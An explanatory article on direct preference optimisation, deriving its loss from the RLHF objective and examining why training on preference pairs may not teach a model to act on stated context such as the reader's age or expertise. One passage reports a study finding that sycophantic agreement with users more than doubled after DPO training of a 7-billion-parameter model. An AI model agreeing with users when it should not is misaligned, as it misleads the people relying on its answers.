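# Direct preference optimisation and its limits in learning to follow user-specified context

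## What are preference training and context?

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers train the model on comparisons between responses. For each prompt, they collect two responses, record which one a judge preferred, and train the model to make that response more likely relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method, known as DPO, that trains the model directly on these pairs, without the separate scoring model that earlier methods needed.

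Which response is better often depends on context outside the question, such as who is asking, what they want the answer for, and what a company wants from its chatbot. Users and developers can write this context into the prompt. Preference training could teach a model to write good answers in general without teaching it to act on that context.

### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns probabilities to the text that might come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

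$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Researchers call $\pi$ a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. In Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. In the standard set-up, the episode ends after the response, because the response does not determine the next prompt.

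Take the question "How does a vaccine work?" and two responses to it.

- **Response A (plain):** A vaccine shows your body a harmless piece of a germ, so that your body can practise fighting it before the real germ turns up.
- **Response B (technical):** A vaccine delivers antigen that dendritic cells present to naive T cells; clonal expansion and affinity maturation then leave memory B and T cells, which respond faster on re-exposure.

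Both are accurate. A policy gives each of them some small probability, and training can raise one relative to the other.

A model pretrained only on web text does not reliably answer questions. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The model learns to answer by copying these examples, but they don't show which of two acceptable answers is better or which answers to avoid.

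### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons provide information that demonstrations lack. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the standard early recipe, used at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations for the supervised stage, which used about 13,000 prompts, and then ranked the model's outputs on a set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs gives six comparisons, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

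Judges are inconsistent, so a method that learns from their choices needs some account of how a choice comes about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response has a score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

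$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, a judge picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning in this model.

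### Reward models and the RLHF objective

Nobody observes $r$ directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers estimate it with a reward model: usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response together. They train it to make the recorded choices probable, which means minimising, over all the pairs,

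$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if the reward model orders it correctly by 2 points, and about 2.13 if the model orders it wrongly by the same margin, so mistakes have most of the influence on training.

The last step trains the policy to produce responses that score well. Rafailov and colleagues state the objective in what has become its usual form:

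$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that developers normally take after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two as an average log-ratio of probabilities:

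$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model. Suppose A and B were the only possible responses, the reference model gave each a probability of one half, and the rewards were 1 for A and 0 for B. Shifting the policy to 90% A and 10% B raises the expected reward by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and creates a divergence of about 0.37. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.04, so the shift improves the overall score. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is about 0.74, which is more than the gain in reward, so the policy would score higher without the shift.

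Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy whose responses are very different from that text can get high scores for bad ones. Second, without the penalty, the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

This procedure is awkward to run because it needs several models at once and fresh samples from the policy throughout. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert describes DPO as combining the last two steps, the reward model and the reinforcement learning, into a single loss on the preference pairs.

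Preference training is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. According to Lambert, by 2026 developers combine it with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and some then distil several specialist models into one. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot say how much of a particular commercial model's behaviour comes from preference pairs.

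### What counts as context

Context here means anything added to the user's question that may change which response is better. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the context and $y$ the response, the policy becomes $\pi(y \mid x, c)$ and the reward becomes $r(x, c, y)$.

For text, adding context is a smaller change than the notation suggests. Software called a chat template takes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) and the user's message, marks each with its role, and joins them into one sequence of tokens, so a chat model needs no separate input for context. In Lambert's example, the system prompt tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate, and the model reads this instruction as extra tokens ahead of the question. A language model can condition on context from the start because it always conditions on earlier tokens. Training has to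 determine how much the context tokens should affect the response.

Context comes in several kinds, and they differ in how much they leave the model to work out.

| Kind of context | Example with the vaccine question |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "You answer questions for visitors to a children's museum." |
| Stated criterion | "Prefer the answer that avoids technical terms." |
| Scenario | "A pupil is getting ready for a class talk." |
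| User profile | "The user is an immunologist who dislikes padding." |
| Supplied document | A leaflet that the answer has to follow |
| Supplied image | A diagram of an immune response that the user wants explained |

A stated criterion names the wanted feature directly. With a scenario or a profile, the model has to infer it, for example that a ten-year-old needs short words. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset that pairs criteria with matching scenarios. One of its prompts requests a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion, the essay should cover nutritional facts and history, and under the other, the economic effect on the food industry. The matching scenarios describe a student with a nutrition project and a student entering a business competition. A profile is even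 less specific to any single question, because the same few sentences have to serve for all of a user's questions.

Documents, by contrast, mostly affect which claims an answer may make, and have less effect on its style. Ouyang and colleagues call a task closed-domain when the output should contain nothing that is absent from the input, as with a summary. On such tasks, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is evidence that InstructGPT's training as a whole improved the use of supplied text, but it does not separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the demonstrations.

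### Context that nobody wrote down

Now suppose an annotator sees only "How does a vaccine work?" and must choose between responses A and B. She will imagine a reader. A primary school teacher may imagine a child and pick A, while a pharmacist may imagine a colleague and pick B. In Pitis and colleagues' formal model, an annotator silently infers an intent from the prompt and then judges the responses against it. Earlier studies found that annotators agree on only around 65% of two-way choices, and Pitis and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the prompts leave unspecified. Carelessness and differences of taste would also lower agreement, so the figure does not measure missing context alone.

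*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the annotations but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction that the annotators worked under. In a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another. A developer who merges the two parts loses the record of which criterion each judgement used.

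Their main illustration is an invented college-admissions chatbot. Its customers are mostly well off, so most rate answers about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, as less useful. Training then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, so the students who need to hear about it are less likely to. The customers' income shaped their ratings but was not included in the training data.

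The same fact can be stated context or hidden context. "The reader is ten years old" is stated if it appears in the prompt, and hidden if an annotator had a ten-year-old in mind but the prompt doesn't say so. A model can learn to respond to stated context, but hidden context affects its training only by shifting that annotator's labels, which are pooled with everyone else's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. The labels from any such group reflect a good deal of hidden context.

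### Preference reversal

Put the two readers into the prompt. With the context "the reader is ten years old", A is the better response. With "the reader is an immunologist", B is. The question has not changed and neither response has changed by a letter. This is a preference reversal, a case in which a change of context alone swaps the better and the worse response:

$$r(x, c_{\text{child}}, A) > r(x, c_{\text{child}}, B) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x, c_{\text{expert}}, A) < r(x, c_{\text{expert}}, B)$$

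The vaccine example is invented, but Pitis and colleagues note that the best answer to a technical question may similarly depend on the user's education, and the best answer to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. "A is better than B" is not basic, but "A is better than a response claiming that vaccines give people the disease on purpose" comes much closer. A model that reversed this second judgement for some reader would have learned the wrong thing.

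A test of whether a model has learned the vaccine case has to keep the question and both responses fixed, change the context, and check whether the preference changes. "Preference" here means only that one response gets a higher score than another. A model that favours plain answers for everybody would also favour the plain answer for the child, so that result alone is not enough. The table gives the probability of preferring A for three imaginary reward models.

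| Context | Follows the context | Shifts but does not reverse | Ignores the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader is ten years old | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| The reader is an immunologist | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The model in the last column has a context-free preference, meaning that it ignores the context. It still picks the right response in one of the two cases, so a test set without matched contexts can make such a model look better than it is. The model in the middle column is clearly sensitive to the context, but it also gets only one case right.

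The same test needs more care with a policy, because a policy gives probabilities instead of scores. Response B is longer than A and full of rare words, so it may be less probable even when the reader is an immunologist and B is the better answer. The reference model may also already adapt to its reader because of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. A more informative test therefore compares the policy with the frozen reference model in each context separately. If preference training has taught the policy the vaccine case, the ratio of A's probability to B's will be higher than under the reference model when the reader is ten years old, and lower when the reader is an immunologist.

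## How does direct preference optimisation train a model from chosen and rejected responses?

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. RLHF searches for the best policy by generating responses and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues instead derived the form of the best policy algebraically, then turned the result into a loss on preference pairs. Here $x$ stands for the whole prompt, including any context.

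### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Lambert goes through the derivation line by line in his lecture. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so for a single prompt it fits inside the same expectation as the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms then fit into one logarithm:

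$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The difference is that these products do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing each of them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

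$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose again that A and B are the only possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0 and equal probability under the reference model. The best policy gives A a probability of 62% at $\beta = 2$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

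Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier researchers with this solution. It is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. They avoided computing it by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. (It would not cancel between two different contexts, which generally have different values of $Z$.) What remains is a preference probability that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

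$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right)$$

DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

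Researchers call $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ the implicit reward of a response. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Computing the loss requires the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model.

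### Rewards that lead to the same policy

The implicit reward leaves out the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, so it is not the same function as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that the missing term makes no difference to the policy. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since $f(x)$ cancels, and they have the same optimal policy. Adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and its denominator $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the probabilities don't change.

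The main theorem in "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" is that, under mild assumptions, every group of equivalent rewards contains one with the form of an implicit reward, namely the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. A policy can therefore stand in for any reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry assumption, as long as the policy can be any distribution.

Since $x$ includes the context, $f$ can take a different value in each context. A reward function might score every answer about vaccines 5 points higher for a ten-year-old reader than for an immunologist. Removing those 5 points would not change the best policy, because it depends only on the differences in reward between responses within a context.

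### The gradient and one worked pair

Differentiating the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[ \sigma(-m)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets gives the direction of the step, which makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the pair counts. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.88 at −2 and 0.12 at +2, so a pair that the policy orders wrongly has much more influence than one it already orders correctly by a wide margin. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

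When the vaccine question comes with a ten-year-old reader, A (the plain response) is chosen and B (the technical one) is rejected. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios start at zero. The table shows this starting point and three states that training might reach, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| State of the policy | Log ratio of A | Log ratio of B | Margin | Loss | Weight |
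|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| A more probable, B less | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Both less probable | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| A less probable, B more | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |

A log ratio of +2 means that the policy gives A about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and a log ratio of −1 means 0.37 times. In the second row, A's odds against B have increased by a factor of about 20, but the weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.426. For the weight to reach 0.12, the two log ratios would have to be 20 apart. Small changes per token can produce a gap that large, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. An average change of 0.2 per token adds up to 20 over 100 tokens.

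With $\beta = 2$, log ratios that differ by 1 would already give a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12. DPO does not calculate a separate KL penalty during training, so $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves only through this scaling. Lambert contrasts this with online reinforcement learning, which applies a KL penalty to freshly sampled responses and in some runs adjusts the penalty's strength during training.

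### How the chosen response can become less probable

In the third row of the table, A has dropped to 37% of its original probability and B to about 2%. The margin, loss and weight are the same as in the second row, where A became more probable. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios, so the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

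Lambert shows a DPO run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the log-probability of the chosen responses can drift down while the margin between chosen and rejected responses widens. This happens partly because both responses depend on the same weights, so a step that makes the rejected response less probable can also reduce the probability of similar text, and the chosen response to the same question often shares much of its wording.

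The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which the pair's loss does not rank. After such training, the policy might have a large margin in favour of A for the ten-year-old and yet rarely produce A or anything like it. A positive margin is evidence about the ranking of two given responses, but one has to sample from the model to find out what it writes for a child.

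### From the 2023 experiments to current recipes

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model, collect preference labels, and train the policy on the fixed set of pairs. Developers often reuse a public dataset instead. If they don't have the model that produced its responses, they first fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, which makes the reference model more likely to produce text like that in the pairs. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

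The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. When the models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues also ran a test in which a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward.

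DPO became widely used some months later. According to Lambert, developers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made DPO the standard choice for groups without the resources for full RLHF.

In the recipes of 2025 and 2026, DPO typically follows supervised fine-tuning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). The most fully documented example is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It reports that the version that reasons before answering improved at each stage. For the 7-billion-parameter models, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 preference pairs for the reasoning version and 260,000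 for the version that answers directly.

Many of these pairs come from a shortcut called Delta Learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the chosen response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected response. The label depends only on which model wrote the response, so no judge has to compare the two. However, the pairs can teach habits that nobody selected for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agrees with the user when it should not. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs judged by a GPT model produced a lower rate than training only on the Delta Learning pairs.

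Other developers modify the loss. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with a version of DPO that averages the log ratios over the tokens of a response. For a response of 100 tokens, its $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to 0.05 on the ordinary scale, so it can't be compared directly with 0.1. Lambert lists a similar length-normalised loss in Liquid AI's LFM2 and a combination of DPO with another offline loss in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025.

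He thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers get higher peak performance from other methods. He also thinks the choice of loss matters far less than the base model and the data.

### When DPO and RLHF give the same policy

DPO puts a trained network in the place of $\pi^*$, but a network cannot represent every possible distribution. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) contrasts real networks with a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A language model has billions of weights, but there are far more combinations of prompts and responses, so for some reward functions the network cannot represent a matching policy. The estimation problem is then misspecified, meaning that the truth lies outside the set of available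 answers.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO fits the implicit reward closest to the true reward, among those the network can express. "Closest" means the smallest KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and those the policy implies, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The proof assumes that the labels are plentiful and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that training finds the minimum of the loss. DPO recovers the RLHF policy if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise the outcome depends on which pairs the developers collected.

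They illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst response are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta = 0$, so each response has a probability of one third. The policy can make the middle response more probable only by making the best one less probable. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the middle response with the worst. Judges pick the middle one 73% of the time, so DPO increases $\theta$ to match that rate. With $\beta = 2$, training settles near $\theta = 0.5$, where the middle response has a probability of 51%, the worst 31% and the best 19%. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88, even though the judges' choices follow the true rewards and the data are unlimited. If most pairs had compared the best response with the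 middle one, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and raised the average reward.

RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward like this, because the policy can always stay at the reference model without penalty. But the counterexample proves only that DPO can fail in a tiny model. Gopalan and colleagues' wider analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

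To test their theory on a real model, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset with DPO and with AuxDPO, a variant whose extra variables absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. This fits their theory, though the extra variables might help for other reasons.

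The equivalent problem with context would arise if a policy could make its answers plainer only for all readers at once. If the reader was a child in 80% of the pairs and an immunologist in 20%, DPO would fit a single margin of about 1.4 in favour of the plain answer, and the immunologist would get the wrong one. A full language model reads the context as tokens, so it can in principle tell the two readers apart. The risk is probably greater for very small models, or for fine-tuning methods that adjust few weights.

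A different condition concerns the quality of the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the formula for $\pi^*$, which implies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the right-hand side can be negative, in which case the best RLHF policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model makes B about 150 times as probable as A even when the reader is ten years old. Training that produces log ratios of +2 for A and −1 for B makes the margin positive and lowers the loss, but the model is still about 7 times as likely to write B as A.

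Yang and colleagues' theorem states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the data. This claim is stronger than their argument supports. They accept that the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign, and attribute the disagreement to DPO's loss, which always falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one and so has no finite optimum, while RLHF does have one. But that difference exists for every pair with a single fixed label, including the pairs that meet their condition. If many judges labelled each pair in Bradley–Terry proportions, the loss would be lowest where the margin equals the true difference in reward, and this would give the same policy as RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues show this for a network that can express the true reward, with no condition on which response the reference model favours. Yang and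 colleagues' condition does identify the pairs on which the best RLHF policy would still rank the rejected response first.

In their test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of pairs failed the condition. This figure is hard to interpret because longer responses have lower probabilities, so a reference model will often favour the rejected response only because it is shorter. The average reward term in the equation was also only 0.20, which at this $\beta$ means a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would pick the chosen response 50.5% of the time with that difference. Either the typical label was nearly random or the reward scores were on a different scale.

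Their experiments with deliberately bad reference models are more persuasive. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline system, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons after a correction for length. Yang and colleagues' variant, which requires a larger margin, won 24% to 28%. A bad reference model seems to hold DPO back, which would matter for a model that initially ignores its context.

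### How well the implicit reward generalises

Even when DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, training on limited data can produce different results. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference datasets, and measured how often each kind of reward scored the chosen response above the rejected one.

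On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3% under such shifts, and by at most 7%.

The other datasets differed in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with the 2-billion-parameter model. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the prompts and had a different model write the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

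The difference also affected policies trained further with iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 13.86% with the explicit reward model as the labeller and 11.13% with the implicit reward. Both runs started from a DPO model with a win rate of 10.09%.

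These measurements are from small models, mostly for chat and summarisation in English, and they do not show why the implicit reward generalises less well. Lin and colleagues cite a conjecture that generating good responses is harder to learn than telling good from bad. An instruction that never appeared in the training pairs is also a change of prompt, so a policy trained with DPO may apply it less reliably than a reward model would. But Lin and colleagues did not change the instruction while keeping the question and its two responses fixed, so the size of the loss on preference reversals could be quite different from 3%.

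## Why does the DPO loss not by itself teach a model to use an added instruction?

DPO may fail to teach a model to use its context even though every probability in the loss is conditional on the whole prompt, including any instruction that the developer or user added. For example, if "The reader is ten years old" comes before the vaccine question, the loss already contains $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$.

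The theory supports this objection. Because the context is part of the prompt, Rafailov and colleagues' theorem covers rewards that vary with context. So does Gopalan and colleagues' result that DPO recovers the RLHF policy when labels are plentiful and the network can express the true reward. A developer with enough pairs in every context, labelled by judges who followed the context, would get a policy that favours the plain answer for the child and the technical one for the immunologist.

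The DPO loss allows a policy to use its context but does not require it to, because each term of the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. No term compares the same two responses under different prompts.

*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for models that read both images and text, the loss treats the input as a single block and never explicitly requires a supplied caption to change the preference between two responses. The paper adds that DPO's gradient never rewards a larger margin when richer context is available. This is true of any single pair, but it is too strong for a whole dataset. If the context varies between pairs and determines which response the judges choose, a policy that uses the context will have a lower total loss than one that ignores it. Whether DPO teaches a model to use an instruction therefore depends on the training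 pairs.

### The context-free part of a margin

Take responses A (plain) and B (technical) again, and let $m(c)$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B in context $c$, whichever response the judge chose. Any two margins can be written as a sum and a difference:

$$m(c_{\text{child}}) = a + b, \qquad m(c_{\text{expert}}) = a - b$$

Here $a$, the average of the two margins, is the context-free part of the preference, and $b$, half the difference between them, is the part that depends on the reader. The policy has learned the reversal only if $b > |a|$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the margins are 2.5 and 1.5, so the policy responds to the context but still favours the plain answer for both readers.

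Implicit rewards measure change from the reference model, so $b = 0$ means that preference training multiplied the odds of A over B by the same factor for both readers. The policy keeps any adaptation to the reader that the reference model already had, but a large enough $a$ can outweigh it.

### Five datasets for the same question

The five datasets below are hypothetical and have not been used in any experiment. In each case, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its initial loss is 0.693. Where the table lists a loss of 0, training can approach that value by increasing the margins.

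| Dataset | Reader named in the prompt | Chosen response | Lowest loss if $b = 0$ | Lowest loss for any $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context omitted | None | A in 70% of pairs, B in 30% | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Context constant | Always the child | Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Context irrelevant | Child in half, immunologist in half | Always A, over a false answer | 0 | 0 |
| Context rarely decisive | Child in 90%, immunologist in 10% | The one that suits the reader | 0.325 | 0 |
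| Mirrored pairs | Child in half, immunologist in half | The one that suits the reader | 0.693 | 0 |

**Context omitted.** Suppose 70% of the annotators imagined a child and chose A, and 30% imagined an immunologist and chose B, but the prompt contains only the question. The policy sees the same prompt every time, so it can learn only one margin $m$, and the loss is

$$-0.7 \log \sigma(m) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-m)$$

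The loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, which gives $m = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.847$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this margin requires A's log ratio to exceed B's by 8.47, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{8.47}$, or about 4,780. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy would write A about 4,780 times for each time it wrote B, although three in ten annotators preferred B. The policy would match the annotators' split only at $\beta = 1$.

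A shift this large could also damage a model that already adapts to its reader. Suppose the reference model favours B by 150 to 1 when the prompt names an immunologist. If the shift learned without context carries over in full to that prompt, the trained model favours A by about 32 to 1.

A company might train on pairs that all contain its own system prompt, so the context never varies. In the vaccine example, this means that every prompt names the child and A always wins, so the loss depends only on $a + b$. Suppose training stops when this sum reaches 2. The loss would be the same whether the policy had $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, or $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, but the immunologist's margin would be 2, 0 or −2 respectively. The policy's behaviour for the immunologist therefore depends on its starting weights and on how the training algorithm updates them.

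Every pair in Ko and colleagues' training data came with a caption, so nothing in the pairs determined what the margin should be without one. This is consistent with their finding that removing the caption barely changed the margin.

A dataset with many contexts can have the same problem. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, observe that the space of possible responses is far larger than any dataset, so different examples usually contain different pairs of responses. A developer could write a thousand system prompts and still show the model each pair in only one context. What the model learns then depends on patterns across pairs. If plain answers are preferred for children and technical answers for specialists, plainness alone does not predict the label, and the model also has to consider who the reader is. But if the chosen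 answers are better written in every context, the model can fit the labels from writing quality alone.

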